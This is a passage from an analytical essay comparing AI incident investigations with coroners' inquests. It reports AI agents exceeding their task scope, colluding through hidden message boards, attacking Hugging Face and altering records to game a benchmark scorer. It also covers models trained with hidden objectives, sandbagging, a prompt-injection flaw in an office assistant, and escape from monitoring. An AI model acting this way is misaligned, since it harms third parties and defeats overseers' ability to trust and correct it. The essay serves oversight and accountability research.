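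Outside monitoring would have been enough to show whether the model in the prescription case changed the day after the mistake. If it had, nobody should have relied on the 200 correct answers. But the monitoring would have had to start before the patient died.

Neither method preserves the model. A perfect signature from a deleted model tells investigators exactly what they need and can no longer have.

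### A body and a model

Coroners normally control the most important physical evidence from the start, but an AI model usually stays with the company that made it. The company can go on changing the model during the investigation.

A preserved model is better evidence than a body in other respects. The first examination of a body may damage what a second pathologist would want to see. A developer can copy weights exactly, so ten experts could each run a thousand tests on the same model without interfering with each other. They could also rerun the original prompt with one word changed, whereas a pathologist cannot test whether a smaller dose would have been safe for the patient who died.

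An AI coroner's position differs most from an ordinary coroner's when nobody preserves the evidence in time. After a death, something usually remains to examine, such as tissue samples, and the body can sometimes be exhumed years later. If a developer deletes the only copies of a model, nothing remains to examine, and training it again from the same data would not produce quite the same model. So an AI coroner should probably start by ordering the developer to keep a copy. This costs little compared with an investigation, and it can be done before anyone decides who may examine the copy.

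The copy has to include the hidden instructions, stored documents and software settings as well as the weights, because all of these shaped what the model did. In many cases the developer holds the weights and its customer holds most of the rest.

### One incident, three findings

Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Their example shows how much the finding depends on who investigates. The company that supplied the model investigates with white-box access, the advice firm that uses it with grey-box access, and an outside regulator with black-box access.

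Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe what each party learns and grade that party's confidence as high, medium or low. They do not apply a coroner's test, so the draft findings below are invented to show what each party might record if it had to find facts on the balance of probabilities.

The supplier traces the steering to poisoned examples in its fine-tuning data, the extra training data that adapts a model to a task. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate this as high confidence. The supplier's finding might read: "The assistant steered clients towards a fraudulent product. Poisoned examples in its fine-tuning data probably caused this. The evidence does not show who put them there."

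A careful investigator would want one more experiment before signing that finding. The supplier could repeat the fine-tuning without the poisoned examples and see whether the steering went away. The supplier would also need the firm's records to say that the same examples led to the transaction, since white-box access to a model doesn't automatically include a customer's logs.

The firm compares its prompts, stored documents and records of tool use. It finds that the suspicious database entry does not reproduce the steering on its own, and that the transaction checks ran as configured. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate the firm's conclusion as medium confidence. The firm might write: "The assistant steered clients towards a fraudulent product and made an unauthorised transaction. The firm's checks ran as configured and did not prevent it. The database entry was probably not the sole cause. The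 evidence does not show whether the model was at fault."

Even this may go too far. In the example, the supplier has updated the model by the time the regulator tries to preserve it. If the firm tested the database entry on the updated model, the entry might have failed to reproduce the steering only because the update had fixed the weakness it exploited. The firm would need version attestation to rule this out. The firm could also still be at fault even though the checks ran as configured, because it may have configured them badly.

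The regulator has reports of what the assistant told clients, and a substitute model that behaves similarly. The regulator can show that the harmful advice was systematic but cannot tell whether the cause was in the model or in what the firm fed it. Its finding might be: "The assistant repeatedly recommended a fraudulent product and made an unauthorised transaction. The cause is undetermined. The supplier changed the model before the regulator could test it."

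Dehghantanha and Homayoun assign low confidence to behaviour seen from outside, because the model has since changed. For a coroner's purposes, that rating seems too harsh for whether the behaviour happened, though it fits the explanation of why. Fifty clients' saved conversations could easily prove that the assistant recommended the product, even if nobody can make it do so again.

When the investigator cannot open the model, the regulator may record the cause as undetermined while the supplier knows what it probably was. This differs from a coroner's open conclusion on a decomposed body, where no one else holds better evidence. An undetermined finding about an AI system should therefore state what the investigator asked for, what they received and what someone else still holds. Otherwise readers will think the cause is unknowable, when the investigator only lacked access. Dehghantanha and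 Homayoun similarly advise investigators to document any gap in their access.

### How much does it help to look inside?

An investigator who can open the model seems likely to do better. Researchers have tested this with auditing games, in which some people train a model to have a hidden flaw and others try to find it. Unlike in a real incident, the right answer is known.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. The model exploited known biases in the reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and further training taught it to keep this secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated found the objective. Those three could examine the weights and training data, while the fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, as Goyal and colleagues recount.

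The losing team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result alone can't show which mattered more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. Later work suggests both helped. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that won the same game in 13% of attempts, or 42% when researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings. Searching the training data and reading the model's internals were both key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the investigator, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

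In AuditBench, a much larger test, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model using different tools and submitted up to ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best three tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0% without looking inside the model. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and collect the target's responses. One of these tools made the target write the user's next message instead of its own. The users it invented kept saying that they worked at Anthropic, which exposed a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. None of the tools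 that examined the model's internals helped to find that behaviour.

The white-box tools helped mainly on easier targets. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had only the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they made the investigator slightly worse on average.

Some tools produced good evidence, but the investigator often didn't use them enough. Having the target continue a piece of raw text was one of the more revealing methods, yet the investigator never tried it in two-thirds of the runs where this was possible. Other tools distracted it. One altered the target's activations to make it more honest, but the target then often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. Sometimes the investigator saw the right clue without understanding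 it. For a target that cheated on programming tests, a tool that read the activations pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code.

An AI coroner's experts could make all three mistakes, and a court might find a model's false confession very persuasive. But Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as their investigator. They think the gap between having a good tool and using it well may narrow as investigators become more capable.

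AuditBench seems to contradict the earlier game, in which the team without inside access lost. One reason may be that AuditBench offered no way to search the training data. Its best black-box tools seem to have partly made up for this by getting models to repeat what they had learned in training. If so, training data may be more useful to an investigator than weights, although companies will probably resist handing over either.

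The "black-box" investigator in these tests also had generous access. It could question the exact model until its budget ran out, and some of its tools bypassed the normal chat format. A regulator who has only a client's screenshots can't question the model or use such tools.

Other experiments also give mixed results. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that black-box methods misled investigators looking for models that deliberately underperformed. Reading activations was more promising but raised false alarms. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), white-box tools helped an AI investigator find racial biases planted in medical models, but one of the tools made it worse at finding age biases.

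Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how much access helps compared with more data or computing power. For detecting lies, access to a single layer of the model's activations helped more than a lot of extra data. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, a detector given one layer and trained on 100 transcripts scored 0.92, while one given only the model's words and their probabilities scored 0.90 after training on 3,000. Further layers added very little. This could make negotiations easier, since a company that would never hand over the whole model might agree to reveal one layer. However, when detectors with full access were tested on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and an investigator of a new kind of incident would probably face the same problem.

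In another of their experiments, a dishonest developer secretly answered an investigator's question with the model's response to a different question. The models were small and gave yes-or-no answers. An investigator who saw only those answers did no better than chance at spotting the switch, however many questions they asked. Access to the internals improved detection, presumably because a whole set of activations is harder to fake than a single answer. This may be one of the better reasons for a coroner to demand such access, since activations can help check whether the company is telling the truth about the model's behaviour even if they don't explain it.

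None of these games reproduces the coroner's problem, because the players look for a general tendency that someone planted on purpose, while an incident investigator wants to know why a model did one particular thing. When Karvonen and colleagues studied behaviour that nobody had planted, they learned about its causes from edited prompts, not from activations. Anyone who can query the same version of the model can edit a prompt. An investigator who could make only one demand should probably ask for unlimited use of the exact version involved in the incident, with the full record of what it received that day.

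### What companies would have to keep

Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of information that investigators of AI agents need. Activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's reasoning and any filters around it. System documentation should explain how the developer trained the model and what changed in each version. Information about tools should include what the agent could do with each tool, what it tried to do and what errors the tool returned.

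They do not expect companies to publish all of this. An incident report should name the exact model and system version and give settings such as the random seed, but it can leave out private conversations. Companies should keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the model itself, with the same version and software environment as during the incident. Investigators could work at the company's offices or through a secure connection.

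In 2025 researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and the public advisories describe what happened. But Ezell and colleagues say outsiders still can't tell whether the model mistook the hidden text for a genuine request or recognised that it was suspicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. To judge whether the repair was adequate, they would also need records of how Microsoft changed its defences.

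Many companies keep such logs only briefly. In 2025 Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues accept a short default period because the logs contain private information, but they want companies to keep logs longer when an investigation begins or when an agent does riskier work, such as handling money.

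In the prescription case, the patient died nine days after the mistake. With a 30-day limit, someone would have had three weeks after the death to suspect the software and ask the developer to keep its records. The pathologist's report might not be ready by then. If the medical practice had chosen to have the developer store nothing, the practice's own logs would be the only record of what the model read and wrote.

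## What have outside investigators learned when companies let them in?

In the summer of 2026, after some of its agents attacked another company, OpenAI gave outside investigators much better access than a customer or regulator normally has. The investigators learned a great deal about what the agents had done, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and their agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

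In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to message each other, mostly about how to cheat on the test. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### What OpenAI agreed to

Three people investigated: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out their terms:

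- They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, spread over three visits.
- They could answer seven agreed questions.
- OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later.
- OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.
- They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves.
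- OpenAI could redact any non-public information, except the general scope and terms of the work.
- They took no payment from OpenAI, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI may have had good security reasons for this, and encrypting a model is much better than deleting it. But it meant the investigators could not rerun the model from points in the transcripts, the method that gave Anthropic its clearest evidence about Claude. The investigators had grey-box access, with far better logs than most grey-box investigators have.

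OpenAI requested one of the seven questions, which was whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It had, because agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be hacked in the intended way. The finding was useful, but a company would probably rather discuss a faulty test than its own training methods.

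### What METR had wanted

METR had published its standard for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the post. METR wanted investigators to identify the motives behind an agent's misbehaviour, find out how training and deployment had produced them, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

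| Access METR wanted | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to recreate them | Nearly complete transcripts for the main week, by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None, because training was out of scope |
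| Ideally, retraining without some of the data to see what changed | None, for the same reason |

METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public some basic facts sooner. Its work at OpenAI was clearly a narrower investigation.

### How two more visits changed the report

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and part of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI supplied another 200 or so transcripts and the full set of messages, which arrived late on the last day. The investigators' first draft warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was.

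On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for broader data, but offered to continue without it if they could clearly describe the gap. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying a complete set would take much longer to put together, and invited them to come back with questions about how it had chosen the existing transcripts.

During the second visit, the investigators tried to trace messages to the agents that had written them. A random sample contained 15 messages about the attack, and they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

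OpenAI then assembled a much larger set, using a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. On the third visit, in mid-August, they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had sent them, and probably identified the source of six more.

The new data changed the investigators' account of what happened as well as their confidence in it. They learned that the agents had altered some of the records, apparently only in small ways, though more serious changes could have gone unnoticed. They also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to the others. They had thought it was a stage of a project.

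If OpenAI had allowed only the first visit, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity, from transcripts the company had picked. Nobody would have known that figure, because the investigators only began to work it out on the second visit.

The investigators had no legal power to get the rest. Their main leverage was probably that they could publish a description of what was missing, which OpenAI may have preferred to avoid. That worked here, but a company that cared less about its reputation could have chosen not to provide the missing material.

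### An unreliable assistant

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three people could not read them in six days. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the reading.

Wijk and colleagues report that their AI assistants sometimes made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to side with the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had sent Hugging Face malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another copy of Sol check the summary, the second copy suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the plan.

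The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. A rule like the one that keeps an accused doctor away from the post-mortem would presumably have kept Sol away from these transcripts. A model from another company might still have made mistakes, but it would have had less in common with the agents under investigation.

The investigators think a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. But nobody could have finished the work by hand in the time available, and future incidents may well produce more transcripts.

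### What they established

The evidence is strongest on what happened. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, sharing discoveries and stolen credentials, and some gave orders to others. The messages and transcripts support each other on this. They also fit the account of when the agents were shut out given by Hugging Face, which was the victim and had no reason to protect OpenAI.

The investigators also found strong evidence that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, and another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but carried on because its task was impossible and "peers" were doing it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did.

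One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. Another blocked a plan to email a dataset's owner because it would be "social engineering", or manipulating a person to get access. These cases were rare, but they make it harder to argue that the agents couldn't tell that anything was wrong.

### What they hedged

The agents' motive for attacking Hugging Face is less certain. OpenAI first said that they wanted to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, Sol classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' work. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives often overlapped.

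This finding also relies on what the agents wrote in their chains of thought. Two weeks after the report came out, Anthropic withdrew its explanation of the Claude incidents because the explanation had relied too heavily on the same kind of evidence. Without the main model, the investigators could not test whether agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had already known how the scorer worked.

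The investigators also looked for deception. They found only a few weak signs that agents intended to hide things from people rather than from automatic checks, but they could not rule out a small number of worse cases.

One gap looks easier to fill. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. The investigators suspect that something outside the agents shut them down, but do not know what. OpenAI's own systems might well have recorded the reason. If so, someone with access to those records could establish the cause, even though the three outside investigators could not.

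### What nobody asked them to find out

The agreement left out several of the questions that METR had wanted such investigations to answer:

- how the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were any good

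The investigators did not check OpenAI's separate report on the incident either, and did not see it before both reports came out on 26 August.

The choice of dates also limited what the investigators could learn. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they went on compromising its own systems after 13 July. The investigators saw one transcript from late June, in which agents were already leaving messages for each other. OpenAI had erased the messages from that earlier board on 6 July, when it replaced the affected system to fix a security problem. There is no sign that it meant to destroy evidence, but the messages might have helped show how the cooperation began.

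People ask five questions about the cause of an AI incident. The investigators answered "what happened?" well and "why did the model act as it did?" in part. They could say something about which component had failed because they looked at the test, but they could say little about the safeguards. They left others to establish the full extent of the harm. They did not answer the question about training because the agreement did not cover it.

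An undetermined finding would be wrong for that last question, because readers would think the investigators had looked and could not tell, when in fact they had agreed not to look. A short narrative in the coroner's style might read: "About 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Many recognised that it was outside their task. Most were probably trying to learn how to deceive a scoring system. The investigators did not examine how training led to this." Wijk and colleagues distinguish throughout between what they could not determine and what they agreed not to examine, which is one of the best things about their report.

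### Wanting to be invited back

OpenAI had the right to redact the report but seems to have removed little of substance. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased the rest, and it cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but outsiders cannot check this. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

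More worryingly, the investigators admit in a footnote that they were concerned a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that such concerns "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

Disclosing the pressure was honest, but neither disclosure nor refusing payment removes it. METR seems well funded, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months according to its own list of updates, but money cannot replace access to a company's transcripts. The effect of the pressure would also be hard to see from outside. It might influence which example the investigators put first or whether they argue about a redaction, and every fact in the report could still be true.

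### A strong precedent or a short leash?

The investigators call the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice let them return for more. Several of the published findings are embarrassing for the company.

Critics thought the terms were much too narrow. One was Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit. Khlaaf told the *New York Times* that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the makers of those systems also worry about intellectual property. "I think that it can be done for A.I. providers," Khlaaf said.

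Some readers of the report went further and objected to the tiny team, the short period and the use of Sol to examine its own conduct. A few thought the investigation did not count as independent because OpenAI could edit the report and decide whether to invite its writers again. One argued the investigators should have withdrawn once they saw the agents had begun cooperating before the main period under study.

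Withdrawing would probably have been a mistake, because the public would then have had only OpenAI's account. But the critics are right to object to the narrow terms, because OpenAI left out the questions most likely to show whether the same thing would happen again.

In September, Fortune (2026) reported another case, in which OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki and run a message board of their own. Pat Ryan, a member of the US Congress, said he and a colleague, Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar incidents, and that the company had refused to answer. The METR and Redwood investigators could not supply the answer because their agreement did not cover wider patterns.

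### Other agreements, before and since

Companies have offered outside investigators quite different terms at different times. The four companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave METR more access to private information and more editorial independence than it had received in earlier work. The report, published in May, listed 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before METR published it the following month.

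Newer agreements place outsiders inside a company before anything goes wrong. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

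| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Who may redact | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI decided what access to provide | OpenAI had to review and approve the text | METR, after approval |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions | OpenAI, for any non-public information | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions |
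| METR staff at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic grants the access | Anthropic, within narrow limits | METR, with no veto for Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | OpenAI and each assessor agree it | OpenAI, for confidential information | The assessors, though OpenAI can request a delay |
| A coroner's inquest | The law, and the coroner within it | No company can edit the findings | The coroner, normally in public |

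An outsider embedded at the company can ask staff to save a model or a set of messages on the day of an incident, and will know whom to ask. The Hugging Face investigators, by contrast, arrived more than two weeks after the attack. But someone who works with the engineers every day may find it harder to write that they were careless. The company can also ask the outsider to leave, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

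Investigations that a company consents to can produce criticism of it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which METR published in October, describes a three-week test by one METR employee and one from Redwood. They found several ways for agents to escape OpenAI's monitoring, and learned that the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models.

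The next direct comparison should be METR's investigation of the four Claude incidents. METR's list of updates to 5 November includes two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report but nothing on the incidents. The list also omits the OpenAI investigation, so METR may have published a report on the incidents elsewhere. If METR does report, it will be useful to know whether it could query the models and examine their training, since Anthropic has already done both.

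### What a coroner could and could not have done

No coroner could have investigated the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody died. If a similar attack had shut down a hospital and a patient had died, a coroner could have begun an investigation without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI could not have chosen the dates or edited the findings, and the coroner would not have needed its goodwill to investigate again.

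The coroner's questions might still have been too narrow. OpenAI could have argued that what happened inside the model was irrelevant, as the developer might in the prescription case. But Parliament set the limits on those questions for every inquest, without negotiating them with the company under investigation.

Information obtained through legal powers can also stay private. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. According to Fortune, the European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the German wiki but would not say when it arrived.

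The investigation, which OpenAI consented to, was much faster than an inquest usually is. The investigators published six weeks after the attack ended, while Molly Russell's inquest ended almost five years after she died. OpenAI also gave them help that a coroner might have struggled to get. It ran new searches at their request and paid for an enormous amount of computing. Its researchers answered questions at an unusually busy time, and the investigators found them open and helpful. A coroner can order a researcher to give evidence, but a witness accompanied by a lawyer is less likely to volunteer gaps in the evidence, such as an incomplete set of transcripts.

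## Does an undetermined finding help prevention or shield those responsible?

Even an investigator with full legal powers will sometimes fail to find a cause, and must then decide what to report. An American air crash suggests that admitting that the cause is unknown can help investigators find it later. But medical examiners in Maryland for years recorded deaths as "undetermined" that other pathologists would have attributed to restraint, usually by the police.

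### Two explanations for flight 585

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, was about to land at Colorado Springs in gusting wind. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *No Conclusive Evidence Found To Explain Boeing 737 Crash* (1993), the plane rolled abruptly to the right, pitched nose down and hit the ground almost vertically. All 25 people on board died.

The NTSB (National Transportation Safety Board), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the crash for 21 months. In December 1992 it reported that it "could not identify conclusive evidence" to explain the crash. The two most likely explanations were a fault in the system that steers the aircraft and an unusually severe disturbance in the air.

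In September 1994 another 737, USAir flight 427, crashed near Pittsburgh and killed 132 people. In June 1996 the crew of an Eastwind Airlines 737 had trouble controlling their aircraft near Richmond, Virginia, but landed safely. The NTSB now had three events to compare, including one in which the pilots and the aircraft had survived.

It ran extensive tests on the hydraulic unit that moves the 737's rudder. A valve inside the unit has two slides, one moving inside the other, that direct the fluid pushing the rudder left or right. If the outer slide jammed, the inner one could travel too far and send the fluid the wrong way. A pilot who pressed the left pedal would then get right rudder.

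In 1999 the NTSB concluded that a rudder malfunction was the most likely cause of all three events, and in 2001 it revised its report on flight 585 to match. According to findings on the website of the FAA (2022), the American aviation regulator, the NTSB had also come to think it "very unlikely" that the cause was a mountain rotor, a rolling mass of air that forms when wind blows over high ground. Boeing redesigned the valve and replaced it on every 737 operating in the United States.

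If the NTSB had been obliged to name a cause in 1992, it might well have chosen the wind, which was plausible on a gusty day near mountains but probably wrong. Two years later, the investigators of flight 427 would have started with an earlier 737 crash already attributed to the wind.

The 1992 finding deserves only limited credit, though, because investigators might have noticed the resemblance between the two crashes anyway, and the finding did not prevent the second one. The NTSB could also revise its finding without anyone's permission, whereas a coroner would have needed the High Court to order a fresh inquest. Flight 585 therefore supports a provisional "undetermined" finding more than a coroner's final one.

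Such findings were also rare, which makes each unexplained crash hard to forget. The NTSB's revised report gave a cause for one of only four large-aircraft accidents in the agency's 34-year history that had lacked one. The other three dated from 1969, 1970 and 1974.

AI investigators might be able to make this comparison much sooner, because thousands of organisations can use the same model at once. In the invented prescription case, a single doubled dose of warfarin is unexplained, but five doubled doses at five practices, all copied from hospital letters, would form a pattern. Somebody would have to record all five in the same place, though, including the ones nobody could explain.

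### Keeping unexplained deaths in the count

British suicide statistics show how much the form of a record can matter. An open conclusion on an overdose doesn't remove the death from the figures, because the ONS generally counts deaths of undetermined intent as suicides.

Narrative conclusions can hide possible suicides from the statistics. If a narrative did not make the person's intent clear, the ONS generally coded the death as an accident. *Narrative verdicts and their impact on mortality statistics in England and Wales* (Hill and Cook, 2011) found that coroners returned about 100 narratives in 2001 and about 3,000 in 2009. On the most pessimistic assumption, that all the doubtful hangings and poisonings were suicides, the official suicide rate for 2009 was about 6% too low.

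The effect was larger in some places. *Impact of the growing use of narrative verdicts by coroners on geographic variations in suicide* (Carroll, Hawton and colleagues, 2012) compared the ten coroners who used these verdicts most with the ten who used them least. Recorded suicide rates fell by about 16% over seven years in the first group's areas and barely changed in the second's. A health official who looked only at the rates might have looked for lessons about prevention in the wrong places.

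A narrative can be more informative for a family than the word "open", but less useful for statistics. AI incident records should probably include both a short account of what happened and a standard code for each question that remains undetermined.

The ONS's presumption of suicide would be harder to copy. It has some research behind it, but nobody has similar evidence about unexplained AI incidents, so counting them all as model failures would be a guess. They could have a separate column in the statistics.

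### Deaths under restraint in Maryland

In 2021 David Fowler, a former chief medical examiner of Maryland, testified at the trial of Derek Chauvin, the Minneapolis police officer who had knelt on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes. Fowler said that a combination of factors had killed Floyd and that the manner of death was undetermined. The jury convicted Chauvin of murder. More than 450 medical experts then called for a review of deaths in custody during Fowler's time in charge, from 2003 to 2019.

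The Maryland Office of the Attorney General (2025) published the results of an audit of deaths in custody. The audit's designers selected 87 of 1,313 deaths, all cases in which someone had died unexpectedly during or soon after physical restraint. They recruited 12 forensic pathologists, seven working in the United States and five abroad. Three of them read each file independently, without knowing what the medical examiner's office had concluded or, at first, the race of the person who had died. The designers could not hide police involvement, because details such as handcuffs revealed it. When the three reviewers disagreed, they met to try to reach agreement.

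"Homicide" in this system means that another person's deliberate act led to the death, whether or not that person intended to kill or committed a crime.

| Original finding | Cases | Reviewers: homicide | Reviewers: accident | Reviewers: natural | Reviewers: undetermined | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accident | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
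| Undetermined | 59 | 29 | 6 | 0 | 13 | 11 |
| **Total** | **87** | **48** | **11** | **1** | **14** | **13** |

The reviewers agreed on homicide in 36 cases that the office had recorded as something else, 29 of them as "undetermined". In 19 of those 29, all three reviewers had chosen homicide before they discussed the case.

The office often knew roughly what had happened. In a number of cases it accepted that restraint had contributed to the death, but wrote "undetermined" because it could not say how much restraint had mattered compared with drugs or heart disease. Under American guidance, the test is whether the person would have died without the restraint, so examiners don't have to make that comparison. One reviewer commented that "undetermined" was for cases "where you don't know what happened", not for an examiner who couldn't decide.

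In 42 of the 87 cases, the office had listed "excited delirium" or something similar among the causes of death. The term refers to a supposed state of extreme and dangerous agitation, and the main American medical bodies have since rejected it as a diagnosis. The office classified 39 of the 42 deaths as undetermined, while the reviewers judged 25 of the 42 to be homicides. The office was therefore too confident about the medical cause in the same cases where it was too uncertain about the manner of death. An AI investigator who gave "hallucination" as the cause of a wrong dose would make a similar mistake, because the word describes the error without explaining it.

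The audit also found patterns consistent with bias. Among the 48 deaths that reviewers judged to be homicides, the office had recorded a different manner of death in 30 of the 35 involving police restraint, but in only 6 of the 13 involving restraint by others. It had done so for 27 of 32 Black people and 9 of 16 white people. *Forensic failures* (Fenton, Conarck and Wood, 2025) reported that the audit gave bias as a likely reason. The audit itself is more cautious, because the groups of cases may have differed in other ways and the reviewers may have been biased against the police.

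Another reason for caution is that examiners commonly accepted excited delirium at the time, and some of the key research on the dangers of restraint came later. The reviewers also differed in how often they called a case undetermined. One did so in 10 of 23 cases and another in none of 23. Reviewers chose homicide in 58% of their individual judgments. If they had chosen it at random at that rate, all three reviewers of a case would have agreed on homicide in about 17 of the 87 cases. They agreed in 30, which is well above chance but doesn't make every one of the 30 certain.

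### What the word changed

In Maryland, a homicide finding flags a death for possible criminal investigation, but prosecutors can also review a death ruled undetermined. They did so after the death of James Adell, who stopped breathing in 2013 while police officers in Hagerstown held him face down. The medical examiner's office ruled his death undetermined, and the local prosecutor declined to bring charges that October. Two of the audit's three reviewers later called the death a homicide. In September 2026, the Maryland Office of the Attorney General found too little evidence to reopen the case (*Office of the Attorney General Concludes OCME Audit Case Review*, 2026).

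A different finding in 2013 might not have changed the prosecutor's decision, since a conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. The finding may have done more harm to prevention. The audit's designers argue that police forces missed chances to recognise dangerous ways of restraining people because the records did not attribute the deaths to restraint.

It has also been hard to correct. Adell's was one of 41 cases under review. All three reviewers had agreed on homicide in 36 of them, and two of the three had agreed on it in the other five. By September 2026 the medical examiner's office had not changed its findings in any of these cases. The Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *First Annual Report on OCME Audit Case Reviews* (2025) describes missing witnesses and local offices that struggled to find complete files. The evidence needed for a better finding may be gone by the time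 somebody challenges an undetermined one.

Part of the trouble may be that "undetermined" has no single definition. The national guide for American medical examiners reserves it for cases in which no one manner of death is more compelling than the alternatives. In Maryland's annual report, it covers cases that examiners cannot settle with "reasonable medical certainty", which sounds much stricter. In the invented cliff case, where accident was the likeliest explanation at 45%, the national guide seems to allow "accident". An English coroner would have to record an open conclusion, and a Maryland examiner would presumably write "undetermined". Anyone who creates such a category for AI would have to choose a threshold and publish it, because a stricter one leaves more incidents undetermined.

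### Who gains when nobody knows

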